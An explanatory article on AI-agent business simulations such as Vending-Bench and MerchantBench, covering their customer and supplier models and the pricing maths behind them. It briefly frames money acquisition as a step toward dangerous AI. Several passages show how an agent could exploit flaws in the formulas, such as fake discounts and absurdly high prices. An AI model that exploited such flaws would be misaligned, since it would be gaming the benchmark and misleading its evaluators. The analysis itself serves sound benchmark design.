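# Simulated customers and suppliers in business tests for AI agents

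## What a simulated business contains

A business-operation environment is a simulated business that an AI agent runs for many simulated days. Researchers score the result mainly by money. The business is usually small, such as a vending machine, a supermarket or an online shop. The agent decides what to sell, where to buy it and what to charge. A program works out the consequences day by day until the simulation ends, after months or a year of simulated time.

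A simulated business needs *counterparties*, meaning anyone the agent trades with, whether a supplier, a customer or a rival seller. A formula usually simulates the customers. The suppliers may be entries in a catalogue, or a language model (a system such as GPT or Claude that generates text) may answer the agent's emails on their behalf. The way these counterparties work affects how strongly a large profit indicates business sense.

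The running example here is a vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (February 2025), by Backlund and Petersson of the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, describes a simulation in which a language model operates a single machine. They wanted to measure long-term coherence, the ability to keep pursuing a goal sensibly over a long period, and chose vending because each task is easy on its own. They also wanted to test on a small scale whether a model can acquire money, because AI would first have to do so in many of the scenarios in which it becomes dangerous.

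### The agent and its first order

An agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through tools. A tool is any action the surrounding program makes available, such as sending an email or checking the bank balance. The program passes the model its instructions and recent history, and the model replies with a request to use a tool. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the history and calls the model again.

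In most Vending-Bench experiments, the model receives only the latest 30,000 tokens of that history (a token is a word or part of one). A run can last 2,000 messages, so old emails and orders drop out of its input unless the agent has saved them with its note-taking tools.

The agent starts with $500 and has to pay $2 a day to keep the machine in its place. The machine has twelve slots, half for small items and half for large ones. To fill them, the agent first searches the web for popular vending products and then for wholesalers near its address. It emails several wholesalers to ask what they sell. A language model writes the replies using facts from the web about the real company, and they arrive when a new day begins. To order, the agent sends another email with the products and quantities it wants, a delivery address and an account number to charge.

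The agent then has to wait a few days for the goods to reach a storage room, and an email announces their arrival. Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward by between five minutes and five hours, and a separate tool skips to the next morning. The supplier's confirmation gives an expected delivery date, but the goods may arrive later that day, so an agent that tries to fill the machine first thing in the morning may find nothing in storage.

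Someone must carry goods from storage to the machine before customers can buy them. Backlund and Petersson give this work to a second AI agent, which stands in for a human worker or a robot. The main agent writes instructions in ordinary English, and the second agent fills the slots, sets the prices and collects the cash. Once a day the simulator calculates how many units of each product customers bought. The main agent receives the sales list the next morning and can then raise a price, drop a product or write to the supplier for more.

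The agent starts with $500, enough to pay the daily fee for 250 days if it buys and sells nothing. If it fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row, it goes bankrupt and the run ends. Otherwise, its score is its net worth when the run stops, which is the sum of its cash, the cash still in the machine, and its unsold stock valued at the price it paid.

### A full year with less reliable suppliers

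Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, released in November 2025, keeps the $500 starting balance and the $2 daily fee but runs for a full simulated year. The fees for a year come to $730, so the agent must earn at least $230 to keep paying them.

The larger change is in the suppliers and customers. Suppliers may now quote unreasonable prices or try a bait-and-switch, replacing an attractive offer with a worse one once the buyer has committed. Honest suppliers also try to get as much as they can, so the agent has to negotiate. Deliveries can arrive late, and Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, mentions failed deliveries too. A good supplier can go out of business, so the agent needs a backup. Unhappy customers can write at any time to demand costly refunds.

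Andon Labs based these additions on its experience with real vending machines. *Project Vend* describes part of this experience, a 2025 trial in which the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month.

The second version also changes some practical details. Card payments appear in the agent's account within a day, while cash stays in the machine until the agent collects it. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. Its score is now only the bank balance at the end of the year, as its instructions explicitly state. Unsold stock, which the original version counted at its purchase price, no longer adds to the score, so a sensible agent stops ordering early enough to sell what it has.

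### Six simulated businesses

Four environments from 2026 keep the same basic cycle of buying, pricing and selling but build the counterparties differently. One difference is where the demand figures come from. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *E-Commerce Bench* that the two versions of Vending-Bench use real product and supplier names, but that a language model made up the prices and the figures behind customer demand. Their own environment gives the agent up to four online stores. They took its products from Taobao and Tmall, two Chinese shopping sites, and set the demand figures by hand after analysing the platform's logs.

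Other tests tie demand more directly to sales records. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supermarket with 96 products and estimates shoppers' choices from the records of Dominick's, an American grocery chain. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online store and bases demand on a year of daily order histories for 98,843 products on 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace. The store is a drop-shipping business, so it holds no stock and buys each item from a supplier only after a customer has ordered it. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a network of 20 vending machines using six months of sales from 99 real ones.

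Suppliers differ just as much between tests. An agent can bargain with suppliers in both versions of Vending-Bench and in E-Commerce Bench. In the other three tests, it picks from a list and pays the listed price.

| The business | Where customers come from | Where suppliers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench: one vending machine | A formula, using figures that a language model makes up for each product | A language model, which answers emails in the name of real wholesalers |
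| Vending-Bench 2: one vending machine for a year | Simulated sales that vary with price, weekday, season and weather; some buyers demand refunds | A language model again; some suppliers cheat, deliver late or close down |
| RetailBench: one supermarket | A model of shoppers' choices built on Dominick's sales records | Five listed suppliers per product, with different prices, quality and delivery times |
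| MerchantBench: one drop-shipping online store | Real daily demand from 1688, which the simulator scales by price and other factors | Catalogue records, with random price changes, withdrawals and delays |
| E-Commerce Bench: up to four online stores | A fixed demand formula | 576 suppliers with rule-based prices and decisions, 152 of them fraudulent; a language model writes their messages |
| AutoVend: 20 vending machines | A model of customers' choices built on real vending sales | A catalogue with fixed costs and delivery in about three days |

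The environments also differ in how quickly they penalize inactivity. The supermarket in RetailBench opens with 30,000 in cash and pays 600 a day in rent, so an idle agent runs out of money in 50 days, a fifth of the time it takes with the vending machine. AutoVend lets cash fall below zero without ending the run. A MerchantBench store closes when unpaid fines use up its deposit of 1,000 yuan.

In E-Commerce Bench, revenue sits in escrow (an account that holds the money back) for nine days after the agent ships an order, and the agent must then withdraw it. The store goes bankrupt if its bank account is overdrawn for ten days in a row, which can happen even if it sells every item at a profit.

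### Cost, margin and the response to price

Profit on a single product works much the same way in all six. In one Vending-Bench run, the agent ordered 60 cans of Red Bull at $1.95 each. This is the *wholesale cost*, the price the agent pays its supplier for one unit. If the agent sells a can for $3.00, its *margin* is the $1.05 difference, or 35 percent of the selling price. Selling two cans a day at that margin just covers the $2 daily fee.

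A *demand model* is the rule the simulator uses to turn prices, stock and conditions into units sold. In the simplest kind, each product has a *reference price*, at which it sells at its normal level. If a can has a reference price of $3.00 and customers buy ten a day at that price, its *base sales* are ten a day, before any adjustment for the weekday, the season or the weather.

*Price elasticity* is the percentage change in units sold for a one percent change in price. With an elasticity of −2, raising the price of a can by 10 percent, from $3.00 to $3.30, reduces the machine's sales by 20 percent, from ten cans a day to eight. The margin on each can grows to $1.35, so daily profit before fees still rises from $10.50 to $10.80. With an elasticity of −3, the machine would sell only seven cans and the profit would fall to $9.45, so the agent would do better to keep the price at $3.00.

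In AutoVend, Shi and colleagues use elasticities between 2.4 and 3.5 (written without the minus sign), depending on the kind of site. They assume margins of 30 to 40 percent on drinks and 50 to 60 percent on snacks. They chose these figures themselves instead of taking them from the sales records they used for other parts of the demand model, such as each product's popularity.

### What the agent cannot see

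The Red Bull example also shows why designers hide such numbers. An agent that knew the reference price, the base sales and the elasticity could calculate the best price, so its profit would be a poor measure of its ability to run a shop. A real shopkeeper has to work from past sales. Like the models, Backlund and Petersson's human participant had only the written instructions and the simulation's responses.

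Sales figures are an imperfect guide to demand, partly because the agent's own decisions shape them. If a machine holds five cans and sells all five, the agent cannot tell whether five people wanted one or fifteen did. In AutoVend, Shi and colleagues hide both this unmet demand and the demand figures from the agent. An agent that often runs out of stock will therefore tend to underestimate what it could sell, and may keep ordering too little.

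The agent also lacks some information about suppliers. Fan and colleagues conceal the lowest price each supplier will accept, which gives the agent a reason to bargain and to try other suppliers. In RetailBench, the agent sees every supplier's price but not the quality score that the simulator uses, so it has to judge quality from customer ratings and how often buyers return the goods. Researchers call this kind of problem a *partially observable decision process*, meaning that the agent sees only part of the situation it acts on.

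A language model may also weaken the test by using knowledge from its training. For example, a model that recognised China's largest shopping festival could set its prices from memory without looking at the evidence in the simulation. Fan and colleagues therefore gave the sales promotions in E-Commerce Bench fictional names.

Designers tell the agent part of how the simulation works, but they differ in what they reveal. The AutoVend instructions explain that a fuller machine sells faster and that the same price change can help at one site and hurt at another, but they leave out the size of these effects. In MerchantBench, Shi and colleagues hide future demand and each product's risk of returns, but their instructions to the agent give the exact effect of the store's rating on its traffic. For example, a store with the lowest rating receives a tenth of the normal number of orders.

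## How a formula turns prices into sales

The best price for a product depends on the equation that combines its reference price, base sales and elasticity, so two simulators that use the same figures in different equations can have quite different best prices.

### Five steps from a price to a day's sales

Backlund and Petersson describe Vending-Bench's demand model in five steps. For each item, GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, supplies an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. The simulator stores and reuses these values, so an item's popularity doesn't change just because GPT-4o might give a different answer if asked again.

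In the second step, the simulator adjusts base sales for price. It combines the elasticity with the percentage difference between the agent's price and the reference price, then multiplies base sales by the result.

Further multipliers adjust sales for the weekday, the month and the weather. Backlund and Petersson do not give the sizes of these multipliers, but an agent can notice their effects. In its most profitable run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet told a supplier that it sold six or seven cans of Red Bull on an average day and eight to ten at weekends.

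In the fourth step, the simulator applies a variety multiplier, which rewards a good selection of products and cuts sales by up to half if there are too many. Finally, the simulator adds random noise, rounds the result to a whole number and limits sales to the stock in the machine.

Suppose a can has base sales of ten, which its price reduces to 8.75. With invented multipliers of 1.2 for a Saturday, 1.1 for June and 1.1 for sunshine, expected sales rise to 12.7. If the machine offers far too many products, the variety penalty can halve that to 6.35. Without the noise, the simulator would round this to six. If the machine holds only five cans, it sells five.

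### One elasticity, two best prices

The description of the price step is in words, without an equation. The natural reading is a straight line:

q = b(1 − e(p − r)/r)

Here q is the number of units sold per day, b is base sales, e is the elasticity without its minus sign, p is the agent's price and r is the reference price. Each one-cent increase in the agent's price reduces daily sales by the same number of units.

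If each unit costs the agent c, its daily profit before fees is (p − c)q. Profit is zero when the agent sells at cost. It is zero again at a price of r(1 + 1/e), where the last customer drops out. Between those two prices the profit curve is a symmetrical hump, so the best price lies halfway:

p = (r(1 + 1/e) + c)/2

In MerchantBench, Shi and colleagues use a different price term. A one percent price rise always costs the agent roughly the same percentage of its remaining sales, however high the price already is. Without the other factors in their model, the equation is:

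q = b(p/r)^(−e)

To find the best price here, consider a one percent rise. The agent gains one percent of p on each unit it still sells. It loses e percent of its units, each of which would have earned p − c. The gain and the loss balance when p = e(p − c), which gives:

p = ce/(e − 1)

The example for both equations is an item with base sales of ten cans a day, a reference price of $2, a cost of $1 and an elasticity of 1.5.

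| Price | Cans sold, linear | Daily profit, linear | Cans sold, constant elasticity | Daily profit, constant elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 13.8 | $6.88 | 15.4 | $7.70 |
| $2.00 | 10.0 | $10.00 | 10.0 | $10.00 |
| $2.17 | 8.7 | $10.21 | 8.8 | $10.35 |
| $2.50 | 6.3 | $9.38 | 7.2 | $10.73 |
| $3.00 | 2.5 | $5.00 | 5.4 | $10.89 |
| $3.50 | 0 | $0 | 4.3 | $10.80 |

The best price is about $2.17 in the linear form, which earns $10.21 a day, and $3.00 in the constant-elasticity form, which earns $10.89. The two curves agree near the reference price but diverge farther from it. The linear form has an elasticity of 1.5 only at $2. At $3, so few customers remain that raising the price another 1 percent would drive away about 9 percent of them.

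An agent loses much more profit by wrongly assuming constant elasticity than by wrongly assuming linear demand. Charging $3.00 when demand is linear gives up about half of the available profit, while charging $2.17 when elasticity is constant gives up only 5 percent.

Negotiating a lower supplier price also has different effects under the two forms. If a supplier cuts its price from $1.00 to $0.80, the best retail price falls by 10 cents on the straight line and by 60 cents under constant elasticity, to $2.40. The best price under constant elasticity does not depend on the reference price, so an agent could find it without learning what price customers consider normal.

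Rounding makes the effect of a small price change harder to see. On the straight line, prices of $2.10 and $2.17 give expected sales of 9.25 and 8.73, which both round to nine when there is no noise. An agent has to make fairly large price changes, or watch sales for many days, to see how price affects sales. The section "Learning demand by trying different prices" covers this problem.

### When no price is too high

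The constant-elasticity form has a best price only if the elasticity is greater than one. At exactly one, the example item brings in $20 a day at any price, so the agent earns more by selling fewer cans. Ten cans at $2 cost the agent $10 and leave a $10 profit, while one can at $20 costs $1 and leaves $19. At $200, the agent would sell a can every ten days on average and make still more per day. If the elasticity is below one, revenue also rises with every price increase. A straight line does have a best price in these cases because demand eventually reaches zero. With an elasticity of one, that price is $2.50.

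The problem appears in *EcoGym* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which describes three simulated economies, including a retail business modelled on Vending-Bench. Like Vending-Bench, *EcoGym* has a language model generate the demand figures, but its instructions to the model prescribe the elasticities: 3 for sweets, snacks and alcohol, 2 for fruit, drinks and meat, and 1 for staples such as rice, bread and milk.

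In this model, the elasticity applies to the average price of a whole product group, and the reference price equals the wholesale cost. An agent that moves all the prices in a group together should therefore charge one and a half times cost for snacks and twice cost for drinks. Staples have no finite best price. According to the instructions, the designers scaled these elasticities up from 0.5, 1 and 1.5. With the original values, drinks would have had no finite best price either.

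Low elasticities for staples are reasonable over a modest range of prices, since a household that needs milk will pay a few cents more. But applying the same percentage response at every price is a mistake, because a real shopper would go elsewhere long before milk cost $200.

EcoGym's random noise creates a second way to sell at absurd prices. Hu and colleagues add the noise to demand after applying the price effect, then round the result to a whole number. When the noise exceeds half a unit, the printed formula can produce a sale even if the price has reduced expected demand almost to zero. If the noise multiplied demand instead, its effect would shrink as demand fell.

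### Busy days and the best price

Most of these models multiply the price effect by other factors. MerchantBench starts with a product's real demand on 1688.com for the date and spreads it over the hours of the day. It then applies the price effect, the store's rating and the listing's exposure. The result is an average number of orders per hour, which the simulator uses to draw the actual number at random.

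Listing exposure starts at 20 percent, because a new listing is not yet well known, rises linearly to 100 percent over 14 days, and then declines towards 10 percent. A product that stays on sale all year ends it with about 14 percent of its peak exposure under the formula of Shi and colleagues. Exposure depends on the time since the current listing went live, so removing a product and listing it again restarts the climb.

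None of these multipliers changes the best price. If a sunny Saturday increases sales by 40 percent at every price, it also increases profit by 40 percent at every price, so the same price still earns the most. An agent that expects a busy day needs more stock but has no reason to change its price.

The exception is a machine that is about to run out. Suppose demand for the example can doubles on the straight line, but the machine holds only ten cans. At $2.17 the agent sells all ten and makes a profit of $11.70, and some customers go without. At $2.67 it still sells all ten and makes $16.70. A sell-out suggests that the agent ordered too little or charged too little, but the sales record alone isn't enough to tell which.

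### Customers who choose between products

In the equations so far, a product's price affects only its own sales. That can describe a vending machine poorly, because a cheaper cola takes sales from the lemonade beside it. AutoVend therefore models the choice between products directly. Shi and colleagues give every product in a machine an *attraction weight*, a number for how strongly it appeals to customers at that moment.

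The weight starts from the product's popularity at that type of site and falls as its price rises, according to the same constant-elasticity term as in MerchantBench. Weather, holidays and stock levels also adjust it. When the machine is half full, every weight drops by about 29 percent. A product with only two units on display keeps 40 percent of its weight, because full weight requires five. Sales can therefore slow well before a product runs out.

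The model also gives a weight, U, to the option of buying nothing. If the weights of all the products add up to W, the average number of purchases in a day is:

U × W/(U + W)

Each purchase goes to a particular product in proportion to its weight. A product with weight w therefore sells, on average:

U × w/(U + W)

Suppose U is 30 and a machine contains two drinks, each with a weight of 10 and sales of six units a day. The agent then cuts the price of the first drink until its weight doubles to 20. Daily sales of the first drink rise to ten, while sales of the second fall to five. Of the four extra sales, one came from the agent's own other product and only three from people who would have bought nothing.

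The elasticity in AutoVend governs the weight, so it differs somewhat from the elasticity an agent would measure from sales. In this example, the weight doubled, but sales of the drink rose by only two thirds, because a more attractive drink also increases W.

The simulator draws the actual number of purchases at random around the average, using a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how many independent events happen in a fixed period. If the average is six sales a day, about three days in ten have fewer than four or more than eight. Shi and colleagues add further swings that partly carry over from one day to the next, so a machine can have a run of good or bad days for reasons the agent can't influence.

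The option of buying nothing has a large and less obvious effect on pricing. According to Shi and colleagues, a typical real shelf has only about 6 percent of the attraction of a shelf fully stocked with the most attractive products. But the full shelf sells only 1.42 times as much, because almost everyone who can buy in the model already buys from the typical shelf.

If the agent doubled every price on such a shelf, an elasticity of 3 would cut each product's weight to an eighth, but under the published equations total sales would fall by only about 17 percent. On products with a 35 percent margin, gross profit would more than triple. Doubling the price of one product alone would cut that product's sales by nearly seven eighths, because customers would switch to its neighbours. An agent that tests prices one product at a time would see sales fall steeply and wrongly conclude that it could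 not profitably raise prices across the shelf.

An agent can raise a price to at most twice the reference price, because the simulator accepts nothing higher. A real machine's prices are also limited by its customers' option of walking to a shop. AutoVend represents such alternatives only through the weight U, which stays the same however expensive the machine becomes.

RetailBench uses a similar choice within each product category. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a day's shoppers first decide whether to buy anything from a category, such as cereal, and those who do are then divided between the cereals according to each one's attraction. Cutting the price of one cereal takes sales from other cereals but doesn't affect soup sales. Attraction falls exponentially with price, so each extra cent reduces it by the same proportion. A one percent price rise therefore reduces attraction by a larger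 proportion for an expensive product than for a cheap one with the same price sensitivity, because it adds more cents.

EcoGym also divides sales among the products in a group, but it sets the group's total first. The total depends on the average price and the season, but not directly on the number of products on offer. If only one kind of crisps is in stock, it receives the whole group's demand. If a product runs out, all its customers buy the others instead. This removes one of the main reasons for a shop to offer variety.

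An agent can lose money by misjudging how simulated customers behave. MerchantBench treats the demand for each listing as independent, so removing one gives up its orders without increasing orders for the rest. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 decided that removing weak listings would concentrate traffic on the others, and it went from 47 active listings on day 54 to three on day 322. Its reasoning would have been correct to some extent in a model where customers choose between products.

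### A chain of multipliers with a ceiling

E-Commerce Bench has the longest formula. Fan and colleagues start with the platform's typical monthly sales for a category, convert them to a daily figure and scale it down to the size of one store. They then multiply the result by factors for price, promotions, season, current events and the store's reputation, and by 1.3 on weekends. A summer heatwave, for example, triples demand for appliances and cuts demand for sports goods to 30 percent of its usual level.

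Every product in a category has the same base demand, and the price effect depends only on the ratio of the price to the reference price. So a 400-yuan bag has the same expected sales as a 15-yuan bag if both are sold at their reference prices. In an ordinary market, the cheaper bag would usually have more buyers. The ratio of the lowest supplier price to the reference price is also the same throughout a category, so the expensive bag can earn far more per sale. An agent with enough cash should therefore favour the most expensive products in a category, unless customers return them unusually often.

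Under the printed equations, an agent could also benefit from a fake discount. The promotion multiplier depends on the percentage discount and reaches its maximum at 30 percent, while the price effect depends on the price after the discount. An agent could therefore raise a 100-yuan product to 143 yuan, join a sale with a 30 percent discount and charge customers the usual 100. It would receive the full promotional boost, which is a factor of 3.5 in the largest sale of the year. Real shops also raise prices before sales, but some of their customers notice, which the equations don't account for.

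Two *capacity terms* then reduce demand, one for the category and one for the whole store. Both have the same form. If the ceiling is K units a day and the products together would attract D units, the simulator multiplies each product's demand by:

K/(K + D)

When D equals K, this halves sales. When D is very large, total sales approach K but never reach it.

Fan and colleagues work through the calculation for one accessory on a Saturday during a promotion. The multipliers give expected sales of 128.2. The category term divides this by 7.5, leaving about 17, and the store term roughly halves that, so the store sells nine.

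A factor of 7.5 means that total demand for the products in the category is six and a half times the category's ceiling. Doubling that demand would increase the category's sales by only 7 percent, before the store term reduces the gain further. A general price rise that halved demand would reduce sales by only 12 percent. An agent in this position should raise its prices or put its money into a category that still has room, instead of adding similar products. Since the products share one ceiling, a discount on one also reduces the sales of the others, as it does in AutoVend.

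An appliance and electronics store has a ceiling of 14 units a day, while a car parts and hardware store has a ceiling of nearly 20,000. Stores with only one product category have no separate category term, so only the store's own ceiling applies.

Finally, the simulator limits sales to the available stock and randomly rounds fractions up or down. If expected demand is 8.4 units, it sells nine with a probability of 40 percent and eight otherwise. This keeps the average right, unlike ordinary rounding, which would turn a steady 0.4 units a day into no sales. The random number depends only on the product, the date and a fixed starting value, so an agent that repeats the same actions gets the same sales.

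### A discount that loses sales

The price effect in E-Commerce Bench takes one of four forms, depending on the product category. In the table, x is the price divided by the reference price, and k is the category's sensitivity to price. In the first three forms, k is the elasticity at the reference price. The last column uses the earlier example of a can that costs $1 and has a reference price of $2, with k set to 1.5. Most actual values of k are higher.

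| Form | Multiplier on sales | Categories | Range of k | Best price and daily profit for the can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 − k(x − 1), but at least zero | 11 | 2.2 to 3.9 | $2.17, $10.21 |
| Exponential | exp(−k(x − 1)) | 16 | 2.6 to 4.9 | $2.33, $10.38 |
| Constant elasticity | x^(−k) | 17 | 1.4 to 2.9 | $3.00, $10.89 |
| Quadratic | 1 − k(x − 1)², but at least zero | 16 | 2.8 to 5.8 | $2.67, $13.89 |

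The quadratic form is unusual because sales are highest at the reference price and fall by the same amount for an equal move up or down. When k is 4, a 10 percent discount cuts sales by 4 percent, a 30 percent discount cuts them by 36 percent, and a 50 percent discount cuts them to zero. This form applies to 16 of the 60 categories, and an agent has no direct way to find out which ones.

A low price can put off some real customers because they take it as a sign of poor quality. That could explain a small loss of sales on certain goods, but it is hard to think of a product that 100 people would buy at full price and nobody would buy at half price.

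Under this formula, raising the price slightly above the reference price also barely changes sales, while every extra cent adds to the margin. If returns are ignored, the most profitable price is therefore above the reference price whenever the product costs the agent less than the reference price. Returns make higher prices less profitable, because a price 30 percent above the reference raises the return rate by half, and each return costs the agent a refund and the original shipping.

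### What customers remember

In Vending-Bench's five steps, a day's sales depend on that day's prices, products, date and weather, but not on earlier prices. An agent can charge $10 for a can of cola all week and return to $2 on Monday without losing regular customers. Customers also do not stock up when prices are low, so a discount does not reduce demand the week after. Both omissions make experimenting with prices safer than in a real business.

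In the online stores, past results affect later demand, but only through the record of the store as a whole. In MerchantBench, completed orders, late deliveries, refunds and bad reviews feed into the store's rating, and an outcome loses half its weight after 30 days. At its highest, the rating raises demand by a fifth. The simulator also calculates a rating for each product, but this has no effect on sales. One faulty product can therefore reduce orders across the store, and its own orders fall no more than those for other products.

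Reputation in E-Commerce Bench grows as the store ships orders and falls when customers return goods or the store fails to ship on time. It is the only way past service affects future demand. A new store starts at about 35 percent of full demand and reaches 65 percent after 500 shipments without problems. If customers return a fifth of recent sales, the store loses 12 percentage points. The counters behind this penalty shrink by 15 percent a day, so the effect of a single bad week soon fades, but the penalty persists if the return rate stays high, because new returns keep replacing the old ones.

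RetailBench comes closest to simulating word of mouth. Some sales produce a review, whose rating depends on the quality of the supplier the agent chose. A product's attraction rises or falls as its recent average rating moves above or below its starting rating. But RetailBench takes the number of shoppers who enter the supermarket from Dominick's records, so good reviews can lead more of those shoppers to buy without increasing the number who enter.

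Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) list several further omissions in *StoreBench*, a simulated online clothing shop. The agent cannot advertise. Demand has no momentum, so a popular jacket does not become more popular because people see others wearing it. Competitors follow a script, so an agent that undercuts them need not expect them to learn from its prices and adapt. Prices also do not emerge from the behaviour of many buyers and sellers, as they would in a market.

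## Learning demand by trying different prices

An agent can see from its sales record how many units it sold at the price it charged, but not how many it would have sold at another price. To find out, it has to charge the other price, and it loses profit if that price turns out to be worse.

### A price test on one can

Take the can from the previous section, which costs the agent $1. On the straight line it sells ten a day at $2.00 and 8.5 a day at $2.20. Suppose the agent knows neither figure and wants to measure the difference. Daily sales vary by chance around these averages, and under a Poisson distribution the variance equals the average. After n days at each price, the difference between the two measured averages has a *standard error* (the typical size of the chance error) of:

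√((10 + 8.5)/n)

A common rule treats a difference as real if it is at least two standard errors. The true difference is 1.5 cans, so the standard error has to fall to 0.75 cans. That takes about 33 days at each price, or 66 days in total, which is more than a sixth of a simulated year. Even then, the measured difference will fall below the threshold half the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the agent needs about 66 days at each price.

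The gain from such a long test is small. Daily profit rises from $10.00 to $10.20, so an agent that switches to $2.20 after a 66-day test earns about $60 more over the rest of the year. Persuading a supplier to cut the wholesale cost by 30 cents a can, which may take only a few emails, would add $3 a day on the same ten cans, or about $1,100 over a year.

The test also doesn't show whether the higher price is more profitable. It can show that customers buy fewer cans at $2.20, but daily profit varies by more than $3 by chance alone. A 20-cent difference in daily profit reaches two standard errors only after about 2,200 days, or six years, at each price.

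Testing a larger price change costs much less. At $2.60, the straight line predicts 5.5 sales a day, and about three days at each price are enough to detect the drop from ten. Charging $2.60 earns $1.20 a day less than charging $2.00, so the test costs less than $4. The agent could also try $3.00, where the straight line predicts 2.5 sales a day and constant elasticity predicts 5.4. About three days at $3.00 are usually enough to tell which prediction is right. If demand is linear, the test costs about $16. If elasticity is constant, $3.00 is the best price and earns 54 cents a day more than $2.17.

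The small test gains so little because the profit curve is nearly flat around its peak. An agent that charges the reference price of $2.00 already earns 98 percent of the maximum profit with straight-line demand and 92 percent with constant elasticity. A language model that has seen many vending prices in training may be able to guess that price. In Vending-Bench its guess has a good chance of being close, because the reference prices also come from a language model. This kind of environment rewards a sensible first guess and cheap supplies more than skill at learning demand.

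Thin margins make pricing errors more expensive. On a straight line, the share of profit lost is:

(price error ÷ margin at the best price)²

Price tests are worth more when the margin is small. The can has a margin of $1.17 at its best price, so a pricing error of 20 cents costs 3 percent of the profit. With a margin of 40 cents, the same error would cost 25 percent. Price tests are also worth more when the first guess is far off. An agent that starts at $1.50 gains $3.33 a day by moving to the best price, slightly more than it would gain from the supplier's discount at $2.00.

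### Regret

Researchers in economics, operations research and computer science study the same problem under the name *dynamic pricing*. They usually measure a seller's performance by its *regret*, which is how much less profit it makes than a seller who knew the demand model from the start. An agent that charges $1.50 for the can all year has a regret of about $1,200. Many papers assume the product costs nothing, so that profit and revenue are the same.

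*The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve*, a 2003 paper by Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton, started the study of how to learn from posted prices, according to the citation for IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award*. In the paper, a seller has an unlimited supply of an item, such as a song, and each buyer wants at most one copy. The seller names a price and learns only whether the buyer accepts it.

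Kleinberg and Leighton connected learning demand to the *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each pull either tests a machine or plays the one that has paid best so far. In pricing, each possible price corresponds to a machine. They limited the seller to a grid of prices. A finer grid comes closer to the best price but has more prices to test.

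Researchers have compared three kinds of buyers. If all buyers would pay the same unknown amount, each answer is free of noise and the seller can home in on that amount quickly. According to *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012), regret then grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of buyers, T. If buyers' limits vary at random, regret grows roughly with the square root of T. If an opponent picks the worst sequence of buyers for the seller, it grows roughly with T to the power of two thirds.

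When the loss from learning grows with the square root of the number of customers, the total loss keeps rising but the loss per customer shrinks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of a seller who, after 10,000 customers, has lost about 100 customers' worth of revenue to learning, or 1 percent. By the same rule, the loss after 100 customers is ten customers' worth, or 10 percent, so learning looks more expensive in a short simulation.

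Besbes and Zeevi (2008), in *Dynamic Pricing Without Knowing the Demand Function*, studied a seller with a fixed stock and a deadline, after which leftover goods are worthless. They measured the value of knowing demand in advance by regret, which is the revenue lost without that knowledge as a percentage of the revenue possible with it. They judged each pricing method by its regret under the least favourable demand function. With their methods, regret shrinks towards zero as the stock and the market grow together.

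Besbes and Zeevi point out that a seller who knows the demand function and has plenty to sell can earn nearly the maximum with a single fixed price, while a seller who doesn't know it has to change prices to learn it. They also distinguish between a seller who knows the form of the demand function, such as a straight line, and one who knows almost nothing about it. Knowing the form helps a seller learn faster, but a seller who assumes the wrong form may settle on a bad price. An agent takes this risk when it fits a straight line to sales generated by constant-elasticity demand.

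### Where the square root comes from

Keskin and Zeevi (2014) proved in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model* that when demand is linear and the seller knows neither the line's level nor its slope, no method can keep lost revenue from growing at least as fast as the square root of the number of sales periods. Their proof relies on a conflict between earning and learning, because the seller has to vary prices to learn about demand and loses revenue by moving away from the best price.

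Near the best price, the profit lost is proportional to the square of the pricing error. For the can, a price 10 cents off loses 7.5 cents a day, and a price 20 cents off loses 30 cents. The information a day's sales give about how customers respond to price also grows with the square of the gap between that day's price and the average price so far. Sales at two nearly identical prices reveal little about that response. Once a seller's prices settle around the best one, the seller therefore gains information only in proportion to the profit it loses.

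A rough calculation turns this into a growth rate. Let L be the total loss so far, in convenient units. The seller has collected about L units of information, so the squared error in its estimate of the best price is about 1/L. The next period then costs it about 1/L more. Squaring the new total gives:

(L + 1/L)² = L² + 2 + 1/L²

So L² grows by about two in each period, and after T periods L is about √(2T).

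A seller can do much better if it already knows its average sales at one price. Keskin and Zeevi call that price the *incumbent price* and give the example of a bank that has charged the same interest rate for years. Then only the slope is unknown, and every price except the incumbent provides information about it. If the best price differs from the incumbent price, the seller keeps learning while it charges close to the best price, and regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T. An agent that has sold cans at $2.00 for several months is roughly in this position.

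| Situation | Growth of regret | Value at T = 10,000 | Value at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All buyers would pay the same unknown amount | log log T | 2 | 3 |
| Linear demand, with average sales at one price known | log T | 9 | 14 |
| Linear demand, with level and slope unknown | √T | 100 | 1,000 |
| An opponent chooses the buyers | T^(2/3) | 464 | 10,000 |
| The seller settles on a wrong price | T | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

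The values compare growth rates and omit the constants needed to convert them into money, which matter a great deal over 365 days. *Multi-armed bandits in dynamic pricing* (den Boer, 2016) notes that researchers do not generally know the best achievable constant for square-root growth. The theory therefore helps explain which habits lead to continuing losses, but it cannot predict how many dollars a good agent should lose in a simulated year.

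### How a seller stops learning

The obvious way to set prices is to estimate demand from all past sales, charge the price that would be best if the estimate were correct, and repeat. Researchers call this *certainty-equivalent*, *myopic* or *greedy* pricing. The seller may settle permanently on a wrong price because sales at that price match its wrong estimate, a failure called *incomplete learning*.

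Suppose an agent sells the can for $1.50 and correctly measures average sales of 13.75 a day. It then tries $1.60 for three days. On average it would sell 39 cans in that time, but about one time in five it would sell 33 or fewer by chance. If it sells exactly 33, or 11 a day, it will conclude that the ten-cent increase reduced sales by 2.75 a day, when the true figure is 0.75. If it then assumes that demand follows a straight line with that slope, it will calculate that the best price is exactly $1.50.

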